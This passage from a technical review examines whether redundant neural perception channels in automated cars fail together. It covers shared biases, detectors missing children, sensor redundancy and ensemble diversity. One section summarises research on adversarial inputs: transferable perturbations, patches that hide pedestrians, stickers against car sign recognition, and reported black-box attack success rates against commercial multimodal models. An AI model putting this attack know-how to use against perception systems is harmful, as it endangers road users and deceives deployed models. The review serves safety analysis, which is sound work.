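Later work suggests that models do not always inherit these biases. Salman and colleagues removed the yellow-square effect by spreading squares evenly across all the classes in the new training set, although this worked fully only when fine-tuning could change every layer. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases, often with little loss of performance. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and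 After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) found that backbones pretrained on labelled images were more likely to keep their biases than those pretrained without labels.

Pretraining can even reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned networks relied slightly less on where something appears in the picture than networks trained from scratch did.

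These experiments show that a detector can inherit behavior from its backbone, but they don't measure how often two detectors with the same backbone miss the same pedestrian. Nagao and Machida's simulated street scenes give a rough indication. Their RetinaNet and FCOS detectors both used a ResNet-50 backbone. When the error correlations are estimated from coverage and certainty as before, FCOS's errors correlate at about 0.41 with RetinaNet's and at 0.20 to 0.33 with those of the five other detectors, which is the pattern a shared backbone would produce. But RetinaNet's errors correlate more strongly, at 0.50 to 0.56, with those of the YOLO detectors, so the backbone was not the main influence on which detectors failed together.

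### Different vision parts, same wrong answers

A vision-language model has a vision part, which converts the image into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. If shared errors came from the vision part, models with different vision parts should make different errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) studied six such models with four kinds of vision part. For each question, Zhang blurred the relevant region of the image and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

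The output of the models' vision parts contained information about the blur. Zhang took 83 images where one of the models had hardly reacted to the blur, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision part. These classifiers could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time. But the models' first choice of word changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images, so the language models were making little use of what the vision parts supplied.

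Different models tended to ignore the image on the same questions. When Zhang ranked the questions by how strongly each model reacted to the blur, the rankings of two models correlated at 0.40 on average, with averages of 0.51 within a family and 0.37 between families. Zhang suggests this may be because developers pretrain the vision parts in similar ways. Alternatively, any model that has read enough text may be able to guess an answer to some questions from their wording, in which case a new vision part would not help.

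Zhang also reports that three models with different vision parts converged on the same confident wrong answers, but the evidence for this is thin. It consists of 11 questions, which Zhang selected because all three models got them wrong with high confidence and hardly reacted to the blur. Two of the models belong to the same family, Qwen. Some of the questions only ask whether an object is present, so models that get them wrong must give the same answer.

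Ignoring the image does not always go with more errors, either. On one test, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where it reacted least to the image and none wrong in the fifth where it reacted most. On another test, it got 15% wrong where it reacted least and 25% wrong where it reacted most.

### All worse on children, but the same children?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. Every detector missed a larger share of the children than of the adults.

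| Detector | Type of backbone | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | not listed | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | ResNeXt-101 | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| ALFNet | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | ResNet-50 | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| MGAN | VGG-16 | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 61.3% |

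On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night, the detectors missed an average of 63.2% of children.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. If so, the image contains too little information, and adding another camera network would not fix that. But only 3% of the labelled pedestrians were children, so if the training sets were similar, the detectors may have had too few examples to learn from. Comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two explanations.

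The figures give each detector's miss rate for children as a group but don't identify which children it missed, so they can't show whether all eight detectors missed the same ones. Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children and Cascade R-CNN missed 157. The number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 154, and would be about 41 if the two detectors' misses among children were independent. The number missed by all eight could also be anywhere from 0 to 154, and would be less than one if all eight detectors' misses were independent.

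The age gap alone creates very little correlation. Suppose Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed children independently of each other, and adults too. In the combined group, they would both miss the same person about 1.4 times as often as independence predicts, and their errors would correlate at only 0.02. Two detectors can thus share a serious bias against children while their errors on individual people are almost uncorrelated. The bias would be just as unfair and dangerous, but a second detector would find most of the children the first one missed.

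The same caution applies to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight detectors, including four from Li and colleagues' study. Hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines disagreements between camera and lidar detectors object by object. A similar record for each pedestrian would show whether the eight detectors miss the same people.

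### Blind spots that only one model has

Group averages can show that two detectors missed different people when their miss rates are far enough apart. RetinaNet missed 262 children and Faster R-CNN missed 154, so Faster R-CNN must have found at least 108 of the children RetinaNet missed. Both detectors have the same type of backbone, but this did not make them fail on the same set of children.

The difference was much larger on BDD100K, where Li and colleagues also recorded skin tone. Of 2,724 pedestrians with light skin, CSP missed 1,672 and Cascade R-CNN missed 142, so Cascade R-CNN found at least 1,530 people whom CSP missed. The figures for people with dark skin were similar. Differences in training data or confidence thresholds may explain the gap, but the images contained enough information to detect these people, since Cascade R-CNN found them.

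This kind of blind spot can be fixed, though the fix may be to replace the weaker detector. Cascade R-CNN would detect nearly everything CSP misses, but CSP would detect at most 142 of the objects Cascade R-CNN misses, and the actual number can't be determined from these figures.

Nagao and Machida's results show how quickly the benefit runs out as a system that starts with YOLOv8n gains more detectors.

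| Detectors in the system | All wrong on the same item |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 19.4% |
| and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| and RetinaNet | 6.8% |
| and FCOS | 5.0% |
| and SSD | 4.4% |

Adding the first dissimilar detector halved the share of items that every detector got wrong, but adding the fourth lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of the decline comes from the way coverage counts false alarms. Nagao and Machida do not sort the remaining 4.4% by cause, so the portion that better training data could remove is unknown.

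## Adversarial inputs that fool networks they were not made for

An adversarial input is an input deliberately altered to make a network fail, often so slightly that people see no difference. Adversarial transfer happens when an input altered to fool one network also fools another. Because of transfer, an attacker who has studied only one redundant channel, or a public network that resembles it, may be able to fool several channels at once.

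### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half and trained small networks on each half. They then altered test digits just enough to make one network misread all of them, and tested the other networks on the altered digits. The table gives the share of digits that each network misread. Change size is the typical change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

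| Change to the digits | First network | Same data, other architecture | Same architecture, other half of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, size about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Training the networks on separate data weakened the transfer considerably but did not prevent it. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

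Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs, which means many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Networks that have learned similar weights for the same task will add up these changes in similar ways, so an input made to fool one can also fool another.

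Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the directions that fool one digit classifier overlap with those that fool another. They looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of limited size would fool the first classifier. For one fully connected network they found 44 such directions per image on average, and 25 of them also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks the numbers were 15 and 2, but random mixtures of those 15 directions still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

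### The fragile-feature explanation

The most influential account of transfer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

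It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it unreliable. The shape of a cat's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture that happens to be common in cat photographs may be fragile.

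Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, so it will learn fragile features along with robust ones. An attacker can reverse the fragile features without changing anything a person would notice. Because these features are in the data, networks trained separately on similar data will learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses them will fool all of those networks.

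Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR10 training image until a standard network classified it as a particular wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, if dogs were relabelled as cats, every image labelled "cat" still looked like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned to recognize real cats from patterns that people cannot see.

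They also trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images. This is what the explanation predicts, although five architectures is a small sample.

### Replies and rival accounts

Some adversarial inputs exploit quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for altered images that would fool one ResNet-18 but not ten others trained from different seeds. On a freshly trained ResNet-18, these images produced the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made by the standard method. A network trained on these images, labeled with the intended wrong answers, learned practically nothing about unaltered images.

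In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed all adversarial inputs come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images supported their account of transfer, because the images that did not transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing. That seems right, though it leaves open how much of an attack's success comes from shared features.

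In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another reply in the same discussion, Eric Wallace argued that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even if the images have no adversarial changes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the wrong labels carry information. If a network calls green pictures frogs, another network trained on its answers will learn to associate green with frogs.

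*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more serious limit on the theory. It compares networks trained on labels with networks trained on other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Adversarial inputs transferred easily between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when both were ResNet-50s. Fragile features may therefore be shortcuts specific to one kind of training, which not every network that sees the same images will learn. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes less sharply between fragile and robust features, arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones.

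Recent work has looked for the cause inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions to store them in. The directions that stand for different concepts then cannot all be perpendicular. If concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of concept j is:

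aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other concepts i

When a network reads one concept from an image, the effects of the other concepts present add up to interference. This interference stays small in ordinary images because few concepts are present at once, but an attacker can combine many small, unrelated changes so that the interference pushes the reading in the wrong direction.

Two networks will be vulnerable to the same attack if they arrange their concepts alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, with 45 pairs of seeds for each kind of data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network settled on its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. Strong correlations across all the inputs led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,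 They Are Superposition* (2025) also found evidence for this mechanism, in toy models and a ResNet-18. Stevinson and colleagues say their account complements the fragile-feature explanation. In both explanations, shared weaknesses come from the structure of the data.

### Transfer between unlike networks

Architecture affects how well adversarial inputs transfer between networks, but the effect depends on which network the attacker starts from. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns, called patches, that are meant to hide pedestrians from detectors on roadside infrastructure.

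| Patch made for | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 4% to 30% |
| YOLO detectors | D-DETR, a transformer-based detector | 16% to 62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO detectors | 74% to 75% |

Patches made for D-DETR would fool the YOLO detectors about three times in four. A test that used only patches made for YOLO would miss this, and might suggest that YOLO and D-DETR protect each other fairly well. Image classifiers can show a similar asymmetry. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on a convolutional network were much less effective against a vision transformer than attacks made on the transformer were against the convolutional network.

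Transfer also depends on the method of attack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions, whereas *AdvSerial* found little from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different patches and test images, so the weak transfer in *AdvSerial* cannot be a fixed property of the two designs.

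Adversarial inputs often transfer between classifiers of the same general type. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer rates of 91% to 93% among vision transformers and 72% to 82% among convolutional networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that training a network to resist adversarial inputs made it more useful for creating attacks on other networks, including those with a different architecture.

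Some of these figures may overstate transfer, because a patch can also lower accuracy just by covering part of an object. Szegedy and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect with random noise. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tests vision transformers with patches made for detectors, but leaves the comparison with random patches to future work. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not made for detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision only from 36.9 to 33.6. Adding noise to the patched images lowered it to 20.9, but without a score for noise alone, it is hard to tell how much of the further drop reflects transfer.

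### From research models to commercial systems

Attackers usually cannot inspect a commercial system, so they prepare their inputs on public networks. This now works well against large multimodal models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 52% to 61% against three GPT-6 models, and at least 98% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) shows that such rates fall as the criterion for success becomes stricter.

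Cars have proved harder to fool, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs with stickers, and used each method to design stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which made 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives across a rooftop car park.

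In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer. However, with only three runs per combination, a sticker that works 60% of the time would still fail on all three in about 6% of such tests.

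Part of the gap may come from how the cars use their detections. In three of the four cars, once the system had detected a sign for a second, it kept the sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the researchers removed the sign for a minute. To fool such a system, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the sticker hides the sign in 90% of detection attempts, and the car makes ten independent attempts, the sticker succeeds only 35% of the time. Academic tests typically average over the attempts, which would give a success rate of 90%.

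Memory cannot fully explain the resistance, because the one car without it also resisted all six stickers it faced. That car and the vulnerable one both read stop signs, so they can stand in for two channels. The two stickers that fooled the vulnerable car did not fool the other, and a system that accepted a stop sign from either car would have recognised it in every run. But nobody had designed the stickers to fool both cars.

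### What transfer says about joint failures

The transfer rate is measured on inputs that somebody altered to make one channel fail, so it does not show the joint failure rate, which is how often both channels fail together on inputs in normal use.

Nakkiran's experiment shows that the transfer rate does not determine the joint failure rate. The transfer rate between two networks of the same kind was 52.1% or 0.8%, depending on how the attacker searched for adversarial inputs. The networks' errors on ordinary images were the same in both cases.

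An attacker searches for inputs that hardly ever occur by chance. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary image. In one of their tests, a network classified no digits correctly after adversarial changes, but still classified 51% correctly after random noise about 16 times as strong. Two detectors could therefore have a transfer rate of 100% and still fail independently on the road. If each independently missed 1 ordinary sign in 10,000, both would miss the same sign 1 time in 100 million.

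That figure would hold only if nobody attacked the system. If 1 sign in a million carried a sticker that fooled both detectors half the time, both would miss about 1 sign in 2 million, about 50 times as many as without the stickers. High transfer disproves any claim that using different channels protects against a deliberate attack. It is also a reason to look for ordinary joint failures, since two networks that depend on the same faint texture might both fail when a new camera blurs it, though the frequency of such failures has to be measured separately.

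Low transfer of adversarial inputs between two detectors doesn't prove that they fail independently either. Each could resist every adversarial input made for the other, and both could still miss a child hidden by a parked van or fail together on other natural inputs.

Low transfer also does not rule out a joint attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial inputs made for one also fooled the other. They then added two pixels to each image that revealed the digit only when multiplied together. The quadratic classifier came to rely on these pixels and the linear one could not, so inputs made for one no longer fooled the other. Applying the adversarial changes for both classifiers to the same image still fooled both.

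Testing cannot easily exclude such combinations. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that full coverage would require finding every region of adversarial inputs that the target shares with any network an attacker might use, which may be infeasible.

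## How far different sensors and viewpoints separate errors

Most of the networks compared so far received the same image as their partners, so they could not recover what the camera had failed to record. Other types of sensor record different information. A camera relies on light from its surroundings, so it does badly in darkness and glare. A lidar times the return of its own light pulses, so it works at night, but falling snow scatters the pulses and dirt on the sensor blocks them. A radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain and fog much better but give a coarser picture. A lidar scan can clearly show a man in dark clothes on an unlit road whom every camera network may miss, unless his clothes also reflect little laser light.

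In Littlewood and Miller's model, combining different channels helps most when the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. This may be true of channels that use different sensors or viewpoints.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a 2016 crash in which neither a Tesla's driver nor its Autopilot noticed a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. The driver's eyes and the car's camera both depended on the contrast between lorry and sky, but a distance measurement would not. The car also had a forward radar and still did not brake, so adding a second type of sensor does not guarantee that a car will respond to an obstacle its camera misses.

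### Two channels that can each drive alone

The best-known case for separating channels by sensor comes from Mobileye, an Israeli self-driving technology company. Its paper *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this approach with sensor fusion, which combines data from all the sensors into a single model of the car's surroundings. Fused sensors often complement each other instead of backing each other up. If the camera identifies objects and the radar locates them, neither can take over if the other fails.

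Mobileye builds one complete model of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar. To make sure each could work alone, the company ran one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. In the finished car, the camera channel is primary and the radar-lidar channel is the backup. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The comparison works well for software bugs, but an outside cause such as water damage could still disable both phones at once.

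Shashua had already helped to write a more careful version of the argument. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do not require the channels to fail independently. Their condition, c-approximate independence, puts a limit on the joint failure rate. If the channels' separate failure rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

joint failure rate ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

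With c = 1, the channels can fail together no more often than independent channels would. A larger c allows some shared failures. Suppose each channel fails in 1 of every 10,000 hours of driving. The table shows the highest joint failure rate that each value of c allows and the error correlation that would produce it.

| c | Both fail in the same hour | Error correlation | Improvement over one channel |
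|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 10,000-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0009 | 1,000-fold |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | none |

The condition is less strict than premise 4, because a designer who knows that c is at most 100 can compensate by making each channel more reliable. To restore a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million hours, each channel would have to fail ten times less often, in 1 of every 100,000 hours. In general, each channel's failure rate has to fall by a factor of the square root of c.

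This works only if c stays the same while the channels improve, and it may not. Dividing the joint failure formula by p² shows how c depends on the error correlation ρ when both channels fail at the rate p:

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

Let c be the ratio of the joint failure rate to p², the rate expected if two channels, each with failure rate p, failed independently. If the correlation ρ between their failures stays the same and p falls tenfold, c rises almost tenfold. Suppose 1 hour in a million contains a situation that defeats both channels, however much engineers improve them. If each channel fails in 1 of every 10,000 hours, c is about 100. If each fails in only 1 of every 100,000 hours, c is about 10,000, although the joint failure rate has hardly changed.

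Like failure independence, c depends on the mix of inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing a car's perception on recordings of many human drivers, because testing it on the automated car's own driving would make development impractical. They argue that any reasonable way of driving changes the mix only slightly.

On its current product page, *True Redundancy* (undated), Mobileye promises a "significantly higher" mean time between failures than the camera channel would have alone. It says that validation takes only tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a fused system, and a diagram joins the two channels with a multiplication sign. These figures are consistent if the channels' failure rates can be multiplied, since 20,000 times 20,000 is 400 million. But the page gives neither a value for c nor a measured joint failure rate. Mobileye was more cautious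 in an earlier announcement of the first cars to combine both channels, writing that the design was "believed to deliver" a higher mean time between failures.

### What a small correlation does to very rare errors

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how sensitive a system of three identical lidars or radars is to shared errors. They assumed that each sensor makes a dangerous error once in 10 million hours and takes a new measurement 20 times a second. The system fails if at least two sensors are wrong in the same measurement.

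If the errors were independent, the system would fail about 4 times in 10¹⁹ hours. With an error correlation of 0.00001, it would fail about 3 times in 10¹² hours, or roughly 7 million times as often.

The increase is large because each sensor is rarely wrong, in only about 1.4 measurements in a trillion. With a correlation of 0.00001, if one sensor is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is about 1 in 100,000. That is 7 million times its usual chance, so c is about 7 million. Even so, the three sensors together would fail about 30,000 times less often than one sensor. A value of c therefore means little without the failure rate and the unit of time. In the table above, c cannot exceed 10,000 because the table counts failures by the hour.

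Berk and colleagues also calculated how much error-free driving each sensor would need if the whole system were allowed one failure in 10 million hours. With independent errors, 40 hours per sensor would be enough. A correlation of 0.0001 raises that to about 5,900 hours, and complete dependence raises it to 19 million hours. These figures don't include the driving needed to measure the correlation.

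The model does not show how large the correlation is in real sensors, but Berk and colleagues name some likely causes. Heavy gusts of rain, objects that reflect poorly and a low sun that dazzles optical sensors can cause a run of errors lasting a few seconds. Weather, dirt and temperature change the error rates over minutes or hours.

Weather can make c larger than 1 even if the sensors fail independently in any given weather. In one of their examples, it rains 15% of the time, snows 5% of the time and stays dry for the rest. Suppose (these multiples are assumed) that two sensors both fail 10 times as often in rain as in dry weather, and 100 times as often in snow. If r is the failure rate in dry weather, each sensor's average rate is:

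(0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100) r = 7.3r

The joint failure rate is:

(0.80 × 1² + 0.15 × 10² + 0.05 × 100²) r² = 516r²

Dividing 516 by 7.3² gives c = 9.7. If the second sensor failed equally often in all weathers, the weather would have no effect on c, which would be exactly 1. Running another network on the first sensor probably could not remove the whole effect of the weather.

In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on proving that automated cars perceive their surroundings reliably, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) expected errors to be only weakly dependent between radar, camera and lidar, because these sensors work on different physical principles. That is plausible, but they did not measure the dependence and listed the question as future work.

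### The same digits from five angles

Gottschalk and colleagues used different viewpoints as a simple stand-in for different sensors. They rotated 3D models of handwritten digits by five fixed angles, flattened each view into a picture, and trained one network on each view. They then tested all five networks on the same digits, showing each network the digits from its training angle. For comparison, they also trained five networks on the same pictures of handwritten letters.

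| | Digits, five views | Letters, one view |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of single networks | 70% to 82% | about 91% |
| Accuracy of all five combined | 89% | 92% |
| All five wrong | 3% | 4% |

The correlation of 0.24 is much lower than any that Gottschalk and colleagues got by changing the training data, the architecture or the starting weights. The joint failures also show the benefit. Individual digit networks were wrong about 25% of the time and individual letter networks only 9%, yet all five digit networks were wrong together slightly less often than all five letter networks.

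The errors were still far from independent. If they had been independent, all five digit networks would have been wrong on about 0.09% of the test digits, but the actual share was roughly thirty times that. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.24 would limit a pair of channels to about a fourfold improvement over a single channel.

Some of the low correlation probably comes from the networks' poor accuracy. Flattening a digit from an awkward angle can make it hard to read, which adds errors that the other views do not share. With only two networks, these extra errors outweigh the benefit of lower correlation. By the joint failure formula, two average digit networks would both be wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for two letter networks. Reading digits and reading letters are also different tasks, with different amounts of training data. A fairer comparison would have used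 five networks trained on a single view of the same digits, but Gottschalk and colleagues do not report one.

They also warn that the result does not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. These sensors differ from each other much more than two views of one digit do, which could make their errors more separate. But the tests with rotated views did not include conditions such as fog or a dirty windscreen, which could make several sensors fail together.

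### Moving the camera by 30 centimetres

Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras on the front of the car in their driving simulator, one in the centre and the others 30 and 60 centimetres to either side, and ran the same YOLOv8n detector on every image. Adding the four side cameras raised coverage, the share of items that at least one channel gets right, from 0.806 to 0.903. Adding a second detector, RT-DETR, on the centre camera instead raised it about as much, to 0.904, and five different detectors on that camera reached 0.956.

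By the same rough calculation used for the pairs of detectors, errors on the centre camera and on the one 30 centimetres to its left correlate at about 0.75, compared with 0.41 for YOLOv8n and RT-DETR on a single camera. The high correlation is unsurprising because the side camera has almost the same view of the street and its detector has the same learned blind spots.

The side cameras also made the combined output worse under all three of Nagao and Machida's voting rules. Accepting every detection from any of the five cameras gave a mean average precision of 0.387, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera alone.

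This result is partly due to the scoring. Nagao and Machida scored the side cameras against the objects visible from the centre, so detecting a pedestrian whom only the left camera could see would earn that camera no credit and might count as a false alarm. But seeing around obstacles is one of the main reasons to add a viewpoint. The experiment shows that small shifts of the camera do little to separate a detector's errors, but it is much weaker evidence about more distant viewpoints, such as a camera on a lamp post across the street.

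### Counting what both sensors miss

The most direct evidence would be a count of the real objects on real roads that a camera detector and a lidar detector both missed. That count, together with each detector's own miss rate, would give c. Neither the two experiments nor Berk and colleagues' model provides one.

Shared misses are hard to count from the cars' own outputs, because an object that both channels miss appears in neither. Aslam and colleagues built a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera network and a lidar network within a zone around the car. It reacts only when the lists disagree, so it cannot detect shared misses. They tested it on a model car in a laboratory and judged the results qualitatively, so their evaluation doesn't provide failure rates.

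Berk and colleagues describe a statistical method for estimating each sensor's error rate from a fleet's unlabeled recordings, based on how often each combination of sensors reports an object. But the estimates are correct only if engineers assume the right kind of dependence between the sensors' errors, and that dependence is what needs to be determined. To avoid that assumption, engineers must identify the objects another way, such as by having people search the recordings or by placing known obstacles on a test track.

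### What different sensors still share

**Occlusion.** Sensors on the same car are all in nearly the same place, so one object can block the view of all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list a child behind a parked car, a fence that hides traffic at a junction and an obstacle hidden by the vehicle in front. They treat occlusion mainly as a reason to drive carefully, since even sensors facing in every direction cannot detect what is hidden from all of them. Distance also makes detection harder for both camera and lidar detectors.

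**Weather and dirt.** Snow can cover a camera lens and a lidar window at the same time. Even if it disables only one, the car loses its backup. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, use the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that overlap only partly and whose performance changes with the conditions. Suppose the radar-lidar channel is unusable in 1% of hours, and the camera channel fails in 1 of every 10,000 hours whatever the weather. The hours without radar-lidar are enough to bring the joint failure rate to 1 in a million hours, a hundred times the rate in the first row of the table for c.

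A camera and a lidar may both clearly record a rare object, such as a mattress that has fallen from a lorry, because it reflects both daylight and laser pulses. Their networks may still both leave it out of their object lists if neither was trained on anything similar. A lidar channel can avoid this error if it reports every solid obstacle in the car's path, including those it cannot classify.

Annotators can save work by drawing a box around an object in the lidar scan and copying the box to the matching camera image. If a distant cyclist returned too few laser pulses for the annotators to notice, the cyclist will have no label in either the lidar or the camera data. The lidar and camera networks would both learn to ignore such cyclists, and a test set labeled the same way would not count these shared misses as errors.

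According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*, Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five imaging radars, and data from all three types help Mobileye and Volkswagen create accurate labels. Combining sensors should leave fewer gaps in the labels, because one sensor can detect an object that another misses. But if both perception channels learn from these labels, both will learn from whatever gaps remain.

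When one car records with all its sensors at once, every channel trains on the same streets, seasons and traffic. If the car never passes a level crossing, no channel learns what one looks like. Separate fleets like Mobileye's give the channels different recordings, but those recordings would have many of the same gaps if the fleets drove in the same cities.

Some information is visible to only one type of sensor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count misreading the colour of a traffic light as a perception error, but radar and lidar cannot tell red from green. A backup channel without cameras would need another source, such as a radio signal from the traffic light.

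## Training networks to make different errors

Developers can give a second network a different sensor, architecture or training data, but nothing in its training then checks whether it repeats the first network's mistakes. Enforced diversity is any selection or training method meant to make networks err on different inputs. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, inputs that are hard for one network should be easy for the other. Most of these methods change the loss, the number that training minimizes.

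### What averaging gains from disagreement

The earliest methods were for networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, in a system that averages their estimates. In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby worked out exactly how much the average gains from disagreement. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, build on their result, which for a simple average is:

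squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the mean squared difference between the networks' estimates and their average. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away and two networks estimate the distance.

| Estimates | Average | Mean squared error of the members | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m and 24 m | 23 m | 10 | 1 | 9 |
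| 18 m and 24 m | 21 m | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 m and 28 m | 22 m | 40 | 36 | 4 |

In the first two rows, one network is wrong by 2 metres and the other by 4. The average is much better in the second row because the errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. In the third row the spread is four times as large as in the second, yet the average is worse because the members' own error grew by 30 while the spread grew by 27. More spread improves the average only if the members' error rises by less than the spread does.

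The formula describes a system that averages its networks' outputs. But a backup channel has to be right on its own, and the networks in the second row are individually no more accurate than those in the first.

Classifiers are harder to analyse. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of diversity for networks that output only a class label. If the networks output probabilities, a similar relation holds for the usual training loss. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) proves that the loss of the combined output is never greater than the members' average loss, and bases a training method on the difference between the two.

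### Rewarding distance from the average

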